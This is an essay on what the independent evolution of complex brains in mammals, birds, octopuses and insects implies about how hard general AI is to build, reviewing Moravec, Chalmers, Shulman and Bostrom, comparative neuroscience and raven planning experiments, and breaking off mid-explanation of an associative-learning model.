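# What independent evolutionary origins of intelligence imply about how hard general AI is

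## The argument from evolution to artificial intelligence

Distantly related animals, including mammals, crows, parrots, octopuses and perhaps some insects, can solve problems they have never met before. Their brains differ greatly in size and layout. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) write in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Most of the intelligence of humans and octopuses must therefore have evolved after their lineages split.

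Since the 1970s, a number of computer scientists and philosophers have treated this history as evidence about machine intelligence. The simplest version of the argument is that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, probably can too. A stronger version adds that evolution produced intelligence more than once. If it did, that may bear on how much computing power an intelligent machine needs, how long people will have to search for a design, and whether the design must resemble a human brain.

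General AI is a system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Crows and octopuses have a more modest ability called flexible cognition. They solve new problems by learning, remembering, planning or combining what they know, where a simpler animal would give a fixed response. The distinction matters because many species have flexible cognition, but only one has human-level intelligence.

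### Terms from biology and computing

The last common ancestor of two lineages is the most recent species from which both descend. Bats and birds both fly, but their last common ancestor, according to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, was a four-limbed animal that lived on the ground. Wings evolved separately in each lineage, and biologists call this separate evolution of similar traits convergent evolution. Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. NCSE's *What is Homology?*, a primer from an American science-education group, explains that the wings of bats, birds and the extinct pterosaurs are all modified forelimbs, and that the forelimb is homologous. Wings are therefore a convergent trait built from a homologous limb. Convergence and homology are also hard to separate in brains, since two lineages can evolve intelligence independently and still inherit much of the equipment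 for it from one ancestor.

Neurons are cells that receive signals and pass them to other neurons at junctions called synapses. The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared the studies behind that number and could only narrow it to between 61 and 99 billion. Each neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, forms about 7,000 synapses on average, according to *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases*, for a total of about 150 trillion.

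Computer scientists measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a million seconds, or about twelve days, performs 10^21 FLOP in total.

### Moravec's comparison with flight

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Stanford, thought that intelligent animals prove artificial intelligence is possible before anyone knows how to build it, just as birds, bats and insects did for flying machines. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he named two branches of the animal kingdom in which intelligence had evolved independently, the vertebrates and the molluscs, and treated birds as a further case within the vertebrates. He thought that "several examples" of intelligence, produced under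 the constraints of natural selection, should give engineers confidence.

Moravec also applied the comparison with flight to engineering. He argued that flight is very difficult with a weak engine, but that "with enough power anything will fly," even a roof shingle, and the refinements can come later. He estimated that the computers of the day had about a millionth of the processing power of the human nervous system, and blamed that gap for much of the field's slow progress.

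Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a companion essay revised in 1978, turned the comparison into a rule that if something evolved naturally, designing its equal cannot be impossibly difficult. Moravec added the converse, that we should not expect to find anything in nature too difficult for human technology to build. The converse is false, since no engineer in 1978 could have built a bacterium out of raw chemicals. If evolution can be far ahead of engineers in some fields, then "not impossibly difficult" is a weak claim. Birds had shown people throughout history that flight was possible, but the first successful powered airplane did not fly until 1903.

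In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, Moravec (1980) counted three times that intelligence evolved: in the line leading to mammals, in birds, and in cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives). He noticed that all of them move about. A mobile animal meets a great variety of situations, so general techniques serve it better than the specialised ones that suit a creature fixed to a rock. This is a reason to expect evolution to favour intelligence under certain conditions, but it does not show how readily a workable brain evolves once those conditions hold.

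In *Reflections on 2025*, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie (2025) revives Moravec's essay at a time when computing power has driven much of the progress in AI. Albanie attributes four intelligent lineages to Moravec, counting whales and dolphins separately from primates, and takes the repetition as a sign that intelligence recurs wherever neurons accumulate, with compute as the underlying resource. The fourth lineage is doubtful as an independent case because whales and primates both inherited a mammalian brain. Repetition alone also does not show that compute is the cause, since Moravec's own explanation, mobility, would predict the same pattern.

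Another version of the argument uses only one example. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, by Hassabis and Manyika (2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, calls the human brain the "only existence proof" that general intelligence is possible. This doesn't contradict Moravec, who had several examples because he was counting flexible cognition, while Hassabis is counting the full human range. But the difference weakens the analogy with flight. A bat flies in the same full sense as a bird, while a crow does not do mathematics, so the repeated evolution of flexible cognition is less direct evidence for general AI than the repeated evolution of wings was for the aeroplane.

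### Chalmers's two premises

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more formally in *The Singularity* (2010). The first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution produced it, people can produce AI of at least that level before long. It follows that such AI will come, absent what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers uses "before long" loosely, to mean within centuries. The second premise is supported by the fact that evolution works without forethought, while people have forethought and so should in principle be much quicker. Chalmers lists brain emulation (copying a brain neuron by neuron in software), artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as possible methods, but does not say which one people will use.

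A critic can resist the argument by saying that evolution had supernatural help, needed a history too complicated to repeat, or was enormously lucky. Chalmers replies by inserting the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises, so that the first now claims that evolution produced intelligence in that way. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but it moves the worry about luck to the first premise, which was supposed to be the safe one. A critic who thinks human evolution was a fantastic fluke will deny that premise.

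### Shulman and Bostrom's two arguments

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found two separate arguments in this material. They call one the argument from problem difficulty. It runs, slightly reworded:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If that is non-hard for evolution, then building a machine with human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
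4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

The argument's conclusion is that engineers will soon build a machine with human-level intelligence. It depends on the claim that some algorithms, or step-by-step procedures that a brain or a computer could carry out, would produce such intelligence on hardware that people could feasibly build. If a blind search found one of these algorithms, it cannot be too hard to find. How hard depends on whether the designs along the way are useful. Natural selection works by small improvements, so it does well where each small change towards intelligence brings some advantage and badly where the intermediate designs are useless.

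Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and grant the fourth. The third requires optimism about human ingenuity, and they insist that the evidence for this optimism must come from outside the argument. The argument is useful only to someone who thinks engineers are capable, but not capable enough to solve problems that are extremely difficult for evolution. If engineers could solve even those, we could predict their success without looking at animals.

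In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman infers that a feature's having evolved sets an upper bound on its difficulty, and that human engineers should come in well below that bound if intelligent search brings a large speed-up. Evolution has enormous populations and many generations, but random mutation tries only designs close to those that already exist. People have much less time, but they can use theory and planning. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, for example, are relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for modern people. Shulman's inference seems right, but the upper bound could still be too high to be useful.

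The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises but appeals to fast computers instead of ingenuity. A genetic algorithm is a program that scores a population of candidate designs on some task, then makes the next generation by randomly changing the high scorers. The new premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the relevant optimisation that natural selection performed in the human past. If so, people could obtain human-level intelligence without understanding it. By Shulman and Bostrom's estimates, this would take more computation than even another century of hardware progress could provide, unless shortcuts reduced the amount needed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They doubted that shortcuts would save enough.

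Both arguments therefore assume that human intelligence was not hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. Under Non-hard Intelligence, many simple algorithms for intelligence are easy to discover, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce such brains. Under Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path leads to human level, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. (The observable universe holds roughly 10^80 atoms.) In either scenario, anyone who asks which one is true lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so they need further, disputed assumptions to draw any conclusion from their own existence.

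### Three meanings of "hard"

So far, "hard" has referred to several things. One is running compute, the FLOP/s that a finished mind needs to operate. Another is search compute, the total FLOP spent on finding or training a working design. A third is how wide the range of workable architectures is, where an architecture is the general plan by which the parts of a brain or program connect.

The difficulty of finding an algorithm, the computation needed to run it, and the rarity of designs that work can vary independently. A program that plays perfect Go by following every possible game to its end takes little ingenuity to write, but no computer could run it, since the game has 10^170 possible positions by Hassabis and Manyika's figure. A mathematical proof, by contrast, can take centuries to find and be only a page long. A narrow range of workable architectures need not make the search long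 either, because a series of small improvements may lead reliably to one of them. Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence combines rare algorithms with the absence of such a series. It leaves out the possibility that only one kind of brain works and evolution arrives at it nearly every time.

Some old disagreements about how hard AI is look different once we ask which kind of difficulty each writer meant. Moravec thought the main obstacle was the computing power needed to run an AI. Chalmers thought the biggest bottleneck was software, and that nobody in 2010 had come close to finding the right algorithms. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an early reply kept in the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, contains the opinion that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, and that existing ideas might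 fail even with a billion times the processing power. All three could accept the same evidence about octopus intelligence and still disagree.

A single origin of intelligence would not help much in estimating how hard general AI is. It would show that intelligence is possible and that one particular brain, with the resources it uses, is sufficient to produce it. Researchers could not tell from one case whether that brain is wasteful, whether its layout is essential or an accident of ancestry, or whether it evolved by a fluke.

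Because intelligence evolved independently several times, there are several kinds of brain to measure. If a small-brained bird can do what a monkey does with far more tissue, then the ability requires less compute than it takes to run the monkey's brain. This comparison is valid only if the two animals have comparable abilities, which is harder to establish than it sounds. It also gives an estimate only for flexible cognition, so estimating the compute needed for general AI requires a further step.

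How much we can learn about architecture from independent origins depends on how different the brains are. An octopus's brain forms a ring around its oesophagus, and if that arrangement supports the same abilities as a mammal's, the mammalian layout is not the only one that works. Notes in McCarthy's files contain an objection to a related inference, that machines should have neural nets because animals do: "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". The writer allowed that Moravec might only have meant that neurons are better than hormones, which is the comparison in the essay. The objection is sound, but it favours engineers, who may be able to use designs that evolution could not reach. Shulman and Bostrom raise the more awkward possibility that the algorithms in an octopus or a crow might not scale up to human level, however general the animal looks, just as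 the algorithms that let chess programs outplay people are of little use for anything else.

The repeated evolution of intelligence could matter most for estimates of search compute. Suppose that twenty lineages outside the human line each had the same probability p of independently evolving flexible cognition, and that at least two did. The chance of two or more successes is 93% if p is one in five, but about 0.02% if p is one in a thousand. The observation would therefore favour the hypothesis that flexible cognition evolves more easily by a factor of roughly 5,000. The calculation excludes the human line because we would not exist to make the observation if that line had failed.

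The numbers are only an illustration, but the assumption of independence is a weakness. Birds, mammals and octopuses all inherited neurons, and according to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once. A lucky feature in the common ancestor would have raised p for all its descendants. Later successes, however many, would then show that intelligence evolves fairly easily in animals with that feature, but not how likely the feature was to evolve.

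## How many times complex brains evolved, and what they share

A complex brain has evolved separately in two lineages if their last common ancestor lacked one. Brain tissue rarely fossilises, so biologists compare living animals, both adults and embryos, to infer what the ancestor had. They have done this in most detail for birds and mammals, whose last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago and, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, looked something like a lizard.

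### Karten and Puelles on birds and mammals

The pallium, the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain, looks quite different in mammals and birds. In mammals, most of it is neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. The bird pallium instead consists of dense clusters of neurons, most of which are in a bulge called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). The hyperpallium, a smaller region without layers, lies above the DVR. Reptiles also have a DVR, along with a thin, three-layered cortex.

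Early twentieth-century anatomists disagreed about what the DVR was. According to the review *Pallial patterning and the origin of the isocortex*, Holmgren matched it with parts of the mammalian amygdala, while Ariëns Kappers and colleagues assigned it to the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the pallium that help select movements. Because birds lack a neocortex, many thought they acted mostly by reflex.

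In the 1960s Harvey Karten, a young neuroanatomist at MIT, traced the connections of the DVR in pigeons and later in other birds. He found that sights and sounds reach it through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, much as they reach parts of the mammalian neocortex. The circuit beyond the thalamus also looked familiar. It has three stages:

1. An input neuron receives signals from the thalamus.
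2. An integrating neuron receives signals from the input neuron and combines them.
3. An output neuron sends the result out of the pallium, for example to the brainstem.

In the neocortex, these stages correspond roughly to layer 4, layers 2 and 3, and layers 5 and 6. In the bird's DVR, they occupy separate clusters. Karten concluded that birds and mammals inherited the circuit from their common ancestor and differ only in how its cells are arranged. *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* refers to his proposal by its usual name, the "equivalent cell hypothesis".

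A few decades later Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, studied embryos and reached the opposite conclusion. The embryonic pallium has at least four zones (medial, dorsal, lateral and ventral), which *A hypothesis for the evolution of the upper layers of the neocortex* describes as common to all four-limbed vertebrates. The neocortex grows from the dorsal zone. Most of the DVR grows from the ventral zone, which in mammals produces much of the amygdala and the piriform cortex, a region that processes smell. By this reasoning the bird's counterpart of the neocortex is the hyperpallium, and the circuit in the DVR must have evolved separately.

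Karten and Puelles used different tests of homology. Karten treated two cells as equivalent if they had the same connections, and Puelles if they came from the same part of the embryo. Neither test is decisive, because natural selection can produce the same wiring twice, and development can change while the adult structure stays the same.

Later work has supported both sides. A 2014 comparison of chickens and softshell turtles, *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, proposed that the common ancestor already made several of the neuron types now found in different layers of the neocortex. This would make Karten at least partly right. But *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the teleost telencephalon and deep homology*, a 2024 study of fish brains, notes that researchers increasingly see the reptile's thin dorsal cortex as the relative of the mammalian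 cortex, since it grows from the dorsal zone and resembles mammalian cortex in its genes and connections. Nobody in the dispute thinks the ancestor had a neocortex, and *Five Breakthroughs* reports broad agreement that the six-layered neocortex first appeared in early mammals.

### When and where the neurons form

Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two kinds of evidence. All three used single-cell sequencing, a method that shows which genes are active in each of thousands of cells. They also distinguished excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more active and carry signals between stages of the circuit, from inhibitory neurons, which reduce activity.

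In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared the order in which the circuit forms in chicks, mice and a species of gecko from Madagascar. Amniotes are the mammals, birds and reptiles. The researchers injected embryos with a chemical that cells take up when they copy their DNA. The chemical stays in neurons that form shortly afterwards, so the researchers could later see where those neurons had settled.

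In the chick's DVR, the earliest neurons become the input stage, and the latest ones examined near the visual input area take no part in the circuit. In the mouse's neocortex, output neurons form before input neurons, and the last to form become integrators. The chick's hyperpallium doesn't follow the mouse's order, even though it grows from the same embryonic zone as the neocortex. Its neurons that formed on day 6 and on day 8 settled in all three stages, whereas in the mouse, when a neuron forms is closely tied to its eventual role.

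The gecko's DVR developed in the same order as the chick's, and its dorsal cortex developed in an order similar to the mouse's. The gecko evidence is thin because the group had only two or three embryos per time point and ran no statistical tests on them.

The mouse and the chick also differ in the cells that produce the neurons. A single progenitor cell in the mouse can give rise to every excitatory neuron type in the cortical circuit, but the chick's DVR needs progenitors in at least two places. The researchers then compared gene activity in early-forming neurons, 3,123 from chicks and 3,634 from mice. When they clustered the pooled cells by similarity, four of the six excitatory clusters consisted almost entirely of cells from one species, but none of the four inhibitory clusters did. Other researchers have found matching inhibitory neurons in turtles, lizards, amphibians and even lampreys,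 so this part of the circuit is probably older than the amniotes.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately. This assumes that a circuit inherited from a common ancestor keeps its developmental programme. They support the assumption with the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain whose neurons form in the same sequence across several amniotes. They concede that the ancestor might have had the circuit, and that selection might have preserved it while its development drifted. They "cannot definitively rule out homology", but they regard separate evolution as the simpler explanation.

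They also point out that nobody has described such a circuit in amphibians, and that later research failed to confirm a proposed example in fish. This doesn't rule out a single origin, because the line leading to amniotes split from the amphibians about 350 million years ago. The circuit could have evolved once in the roughly 30 million years between that split and the one between the bird and mammal lines.

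Study co-author Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's press release *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). The comparison fits well because the two circuits, like the wings, seem to be separate inventions built from an inherited part, in this case the pallium.

### Cell types and their genetic switches

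The second study is an atlas of the chicken's pallium. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) recorded gene activity in 91,829 cells from adult chickens and 142,429 from embryos at eight stages, and compared the results with data from mice, lizards and turtles. Nearly all of the chicken's inhibitory neuron types had a clear match in the mouse, as did excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Excitatory neurons elsewhere in the pallium had diverged a good deal.

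If Karten's matches were right, neurons in the DVR that receive sensory input from the thalamus should resemble those in layer 4 of the neocortex. In their atlas, Zaremba and colleagues found that these neurons were most like cells in the mouse's piriform cortex, which is roughly what Puelles's embryology would predict. But they also found that the mesopallium, a part of the DVR that grows from the lateral zone, contains neurons resembling those in the deep layers of the neocortex, which Puelles's scheme does not predict. Zaremba and colleagues called this resemblance a homology in their preprint, but in the published version they say only that the patterns of gene activity are "akin".

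A resemblance between a bird's neuron and a mammal's is not enough to prove common descent, because even within the chicken brain, cells with different origins can become alike. The hyperpallium and the nidopallium, the largest part of the DVR, grow from separate embryonic zones, and their cells are still mostly distinct shortly before hatching. In adults, several of their cell types are almost impossible to tell apart. When the researchers compared which stretches of DNA were open for use, they found thousands of differences between cell types, but none between matching cells in the two regions. They suspect that the rush of sensory input after hatching completes the change.

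In her doctoral thesis, *Development and Evolution of Pallial Cell Types and Structures in Amniotes*, Zaremba (2025) judges that her data do not support most circuit-based homologies. They fit the embryological account better, but she rejects any simple pairing of regions and describes "a mosaic pattern of evolution", in which some excitatory cell types persisted and others changed greatly.

In the third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) compared enhancers, stretches of DNA that act as switches for nearby genes. Proteins bind to short sequences within an enhancer, and the combination of sequences helps determine which cells switch the gene on. The group trained five neural networks to predict a cell's type from enhancer DNA, two on mouse data, two on human data and one on chicken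 data. They could then give chicken DNA to a network trained on mice and see which mouse cells had the most similar enhancers. This works even when the enhancers have changed too much to line up letter by letter.

Inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal cells again matched closely. Excitatory neurons matched only loosely, with one chicken type often resembling several mammalian types. The closest matches paired mesopallial neurons with neurons in the deep layers of the neocortex, and some neurons of the hyperpallium and nidopallium with those in the upper layers or the piriform cortex. The group tested two chicken enhancers in living mice by attaching each to a gene for a fluorescent protein. The enhancer from the hyperpallium and nidopallium switched the gene on in the upper neocortex and the piriform cortex, as predicted. The enhancer from the mesopallium switched it on faintly in the deep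 layers and was also active outside the neocortex.

These matches fit neither of the older theories. Mesopallial neurons connect mostly within the forebrain, as upper-layer neurons do in mammals, so Karten's approach would pair them with the upper layers. Under Puelles's approach, the nidopallium would have no special likeness to the neocortex. Hecker and colleagues think the neurons may have converged, or the common ancestor may have had cells with similar switches, which birds and mammals then modified and put to different uses. In the published abstract, they highlight only the match between the mesopallium and the deep layers.

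### What the dispute leaves settled

Experts still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was right. Maria Tosches of Columbia University, whose work had distinguished the neocortex from the reptile's DVR, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the findings were closer to Karten's ideas. García-Moreno said, "Both of them were right; none of them was wrong." A recent study of reptiles, *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, still treats the number of embryonic zones and their correspondences as unsettled.

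Karten and Puelles were partly answering different questions. Karten was right that the adult circuits are alike, and that discovery changed how scientists saw birds. The 2025 evidence favours Puelles on whether birds and mammals inherited the circuit, but it does not prove him right. The adult circuits also differ in some ways. According to *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, the integrating neurons of birds send more feedback to the other two stages than those of mammals do, and input neurons in the DVR connect directly to the striatum, a region that helps to prepare movements.

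The dispute is about how much of the circuitry each lineage had to evolve for itself, and it has limited bearing on how many times large, capable brains evolved. All three of the 2025 studies used chickens to represent birds, and chickens are not known for high intelligence. Lizards and turtles also have versions of the three-stage circuit, and their brains have remained small. So even if the common ancestor had the circuit, the pallium expanded greatly in crows, parrots and apes long after the bird and mammal lineages split.

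Birds and mammals began with the same pallium, the same thalamus and many of the same inhibitory neurons. Starting with so much in common would tend to produce similar brains, even if other designs would work just as well. Tosches thinks there are few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain, and García-Moreno compares the circuit to the pyramids of Egypt and South America, which separate peoples built because a pyramid stands up. That may be right, but the shared starting point could also explain the resemblance. Studying an animal that started with much less in common helps show which features an intelligent brain needs.

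### The octopus

The zoologist J. Z. Young estimated in the 1960s that a common octopus has about 500 million neurons. About 350 million are in its arms, at least 120 million are in the two optic lobes behind the eyes, and only about 40 million are in the central brain, which consists of several dozen lobes around the oesophagus.

Each octopus arm contains a long nerve cord with local clusters of neurons that control the suckers and muscles. In 2001, Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut an arm's connection to the brain and stimulated its nerve cord electrically. The arm extended in the same travelling bend that an intact octopus uses to reach for something. The brain seems to start a movement while the arm controls much of the detail, and no mammal or bird limb controls as much of its own movement.

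The vertical lobe is the part of the octopus brain most important for learning. About 1.8 million neurons from a neighbouring lobe send signals to some 25 million very small neurons in the vertical lobe, whose signals then converge on only about 65,000 large output neurons. Connections in the lobe grow stronger with use and stay that way, as they do in the mammalian hippocampus. The chemistry differs, though, because in the common octopus the strengthening does not depend on the receptor molecule that mammals typically need for it.

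The octopus's relatives are good evidence that its brain evolved separately. The octopus is a mollusc, like snails and clams. The sea slug *Aplysia*, another mollusc, has only about 20,000 neurons in its central nervous system. The nautilus, a cephalopod like the octopus, can learn but lacks a distinct vertical lobe like the octopus's. The simplest explanation is that early molluscs had small, scattered ganglia (clusters of neurons) and that the large lobed brain arose within the cephalopods.

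Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. When Albertin and colleagues sequenced an octopus genome in 2015, they found 168 genes for protocadherins, cell-surface proteins that help neurons form the right connections. Mammals have fewer than half as many. Vertebrates and cephalopods both inherited this gene family, but it expanded independently in each lineage.

### Insects

A honeybee has about a million neurons in a brain of roughly one cubic millimetre. The mushroom bodies, a pair of stalked structures that hold about a third of those neurons, are the regions that resemble a pallium, at least in function. They receive information about smells and, in bees, a good deal of visual information, and they are central to learning. A separate structure on the midline, the central complex, helps an insect keep track of its heading and steer.

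A mushroom body stores associations by changing the connections between neurons. In the bee, several hundred neurons carry smell signals to about 170,000 small neurons called Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell responds only to certain combinations of inputs, so an odour activates a small and distinctive set of them. If food follows the odour, a chemical reward signal alters the connections between those active cells and a few hundred output neurons. These altered connections change the bee's response when it meets the odour again. The octopus's vertical lobe has a closely similar arrangement, in which signals spread over very many small cells and then converge on a few. The vertebrate cerebellum also has a roughly similar one.

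Large mushroom bodies have evolved more than once. Sarah Farris and Susanne Schulmeister reported in 2011 that in the group containing bees, ants and wasps, the elaborate form appeared with parasitic wasps, well before social life evolved. A wasp that lays its eggs on hidden hosts must find those hosts and remember places. Cockroaches and some beetles also have elaborate mushroom bodies, while many of their relatives have modest ones.

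### The ancestor of insects, octopuses and vertebrates

The last common ancestor of all three lineages lived more than 550 million years ago. Biologists call it the urbilaterian, after the Bilateria, the animals with a left and a right side. No one has identified a fossil of it, but biologists infer from features its descendants share that it had neurons, synapses and most of the signalling chemicals that nervous systems still use. It also had genes that mark out the front, middle and rear of a developing nervous system. Biologists disagree about whether it had a brain with distinct centres.

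Raju Tomer, Detlev Arendt and colleagues argued in 2010 that the last common ancestor of insects and vertebrates had at least the beginnings of a brain. They mapped gene activity in the larval brain of a marine ragworm, *Platynereis*, and found that the region forming its mushroom bodies uses a similar combination of genes to the developing vertebrate pallium. They proposed that both descend from a simple centre that processed smells and formed associations. In 2013 Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth made a similar case for the insect's central complex and the vertebrate's basal ganglia. Both structures help to select actions and depend on dopamine, and related genes guide their formation. On this view, insects and vertebrates inherited the basic plan of a brain from their common ancestor, and its descendants without such centres have lost them.

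If the common ancestor of insects and vertebrates had a complex brain, many of its descendants must have lost it. Sea urchins are more closely related to vertebrates than insects are, yet they have no brain. Acorn worms, also on the vertebrates' side of the tree, have a largely diffuse nervous system in the skin. Losses do happen, and sea squirts discard much of their nervous system when they settle as adults. But repeated losses aren't needed if the ancestor was simple and complex brains evolved later in a few lineages.

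The genetic evidence can also be interpreted another way. Genes that mark positions in an embryo can be ancient even if the structures that form there are new. The gene *Pax6* helps build the eyes of flies, octopuses and humans, but the camera-like eyes of octopuses and humans evolved separately, from something much simpler. Researchers had made a related argument about nerve cords, taking a shared pattern of gene activity in flies, vertebrates and *Platynereis* as a sign that all three had inherited a central cord. In 2018 José Martín-Durán, Andreas Hejnol and colleagues tested this in a wider range of invertebrates, mostly worms, and found that the pattern did not reliably go with the presence or layout of such a cord. This weakens the argument from shared genes, though it concerns cords rather than brain centres.

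Neither side thinks the urbilaterian was intelligent. If Strausfeld and Hirth are right, it had small centres for choosing actions and perhaps for remembering smells, and bees and humans both inherited the basic plan. If their critics are right, it had neurons and a set of useful genes but no such centres. In either case, the mushroom bodies, the vertical lobe and the pallium grew larger later.

Leonid Moroz and others have proposed that comb jellies, soft-bodied marine predators, evolved neurons separately from all other animals. If they did, that would affect estimates of how hard neurons are to evolve, but it would not add to the number of times complex brains evolved, because comb jellies don't have one.

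### Counting the origins

The table compares the lineages. It includes elephants as an example of brains that grew larger without becoming a new kind of brain. Neuron counts are approximate and are for the species named. For comparison, the human brain has 61 to 99 billion neurons.

| Lineage | Last common ancestor with humans | Neurons | Layout | Inherited from that ancestor | Evolved since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
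| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | 257 billion (African elephant) | Six-layered neocortex and a very large cerebellum | Nearly the whole plan, including the neocortex | Greater size |
| Birds | About 320 million years ago | 2 billion (raven) | Clusters of neurons without layers | Pallium, most inhibitory neuron types, hippocampal cell types | Enlarged DVR, many excitatory neuron types, probably the three-stage circuit |
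| Octopuses | More than 550 million years ago | 500 million (common octopus), about two-thirds in the arms | Lobes around the oesophagus, with a nerve cord in each arm | Neurons, synapses, signalling chemicals, patterning genes | Lobed brain, including the vertical lobe, and the control system in the arms |
| Insects | More than 550 million years ago | 1 million (honeybee) | Compact brain with paired mushroom bodies and a central complex | As for octopuses, and possibly simple forerunners of the brain centres | Large mushroom bodies with visual input |

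The evidence supports at least three separate origins of large, complex brains, in mammals, birds and cephalopods. Moravec gave the same count in 1980, with much less evidence. Insects are a fourth if a brain of a million neurons qualifies, which depends on what bees can do with it. Elephants and whales are not separate origins, because their brains are enlarged mammalian brains. Neither are parrots and crows, whose brains evolved by expanding the pallium of early birds. These cases are evidence that an existing vertebrate brain can readily grow larger, but they don't show how readily such a brain evolves in the first place.

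Some of the three origins are more independent than others. Birds and mammals inherited a forebrain that already had its main divisions and many of its cell types, then enlarged it separately. They probably also evolved their sensory circuits separately. The octopus inherited cells, molecules and genes, but no pallium. The octopus is therefore the best evidence that a complex brain does not need a vertebrate plan, while birds show only that it does not need a neocortex.

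## What birds, octopuses and bees can do, and how general it is

Separate origins of complex brains are useful evidence about general AI mainly if those brains do similar things. If a crow and an ape both plan ahead, planning probably evolved at least twice. If the ape plans but the crow has only learned a rewarding habit, their test scores may match even though planning evolved only once. The crow could still be useful evidence if its different way of solving problems could be extended to human level. But experiments show what an animal does much more clearly than how it does it, so psychologists often draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

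### Planning in ravens

Jays, which belong to the crow family, seem to take the next day's needs into account when they hide food. Sceptics suspected that this ability was a special adaptation for storing food and no help with anything else. To test this, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five hand-raised ravens on using tools and bartering with people, which wild ravens don't normally do. Four birds took part in each task.

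In the tool task, the ravens first learned that a stone of the right size would open a box of food and that other objects would not. The next day, they saw the box with food inside but had no stone, and the experimenters then took the box away. An hour later, in a different place, the experimenters let them choose one object from a tray holding the stone and three useless objects. They brought the box back fifteen minutes after that. On average, the ravens took the stone and later used it in 11 of 14 trials. A bird choosing at random would have taken the stone in three or four.

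In the bartering task, the ravens learned to exchange a bottle cap for food. They picked the cap 143 times out of 144 and later handed over 78% of the caps they had picked. When the researchers lengthened the delay to 17 hours, the birds succeeded in 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the cap.

Kabadayi and Osvath then added a piece of less attractive food to the tray. The ravens chose the stone or the cap over it in about 73% of trials. In a control, when the tray held neither, they took the food every time. When they could use the stone or cap straight away, they chose it every time. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that an object the birds simply liked would have been equally attractive with or without a delay, so the birds must have considered how far off the reward was. They also emphasise that in all eight first trials, the bird chose the right object before it could have learned from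 the outcome of such a choice.

Apes do about as well as the ravens on similar tests, and monkeys fail them. The ravens also did better than four-year-old children had in a comparable test. A four-year-old is far more capable than a raven in most other ways, so there is reason to be cautious about what the test measures.

### How simple learning can look like planning

Osvath and Tomas Persson had admitted in *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) that an ape might choose a token only because it had so often earned food with it. In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), the zoologist Johan Lind worked out how much this kind of learning could explain. In associative learning, an animal links events with each other, or actions with their results. Pavlovian learning is the first kind, as when an animal comes to expect food when it hears a bell, and instrumental learning is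 the second, in which it repeats actions that have brought rewards.

Lind used a model that he had published with Magnus Enquist and Stefano Ghirlanda in 2016, which combines the two forms. It has two kinds of memory. For each stimulus and action, it stores a number v, which estimates how good it is to take that action when that stimulus is present. For each stimulus, it also stores a number w, the value that the stimulus itself has acquired through experience. When the animal acts and a new stimulus follows, the model updates both numbers:

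Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of the new stimulus, which is high for food and zero for a bottle cap, and w′ is its learned value. The learning rate, α, is 0.2 in Lind's simulations, so each number moves a fifth of the way towards the total value of whatever came next. The model picks actions with probabilities proportional to e^v, so it usually takes actions with a high v but sometimes tries others.

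Suppose that the food is worth 6, as in Lind's simulations, and that learned values start at zero. If we ignore a small cost that Lind attached to each action, bartering develops as follows:

1. The raven gives the cap to a person and gets food. The sight of the person acquires a value of 1.2, a fifth of 6.
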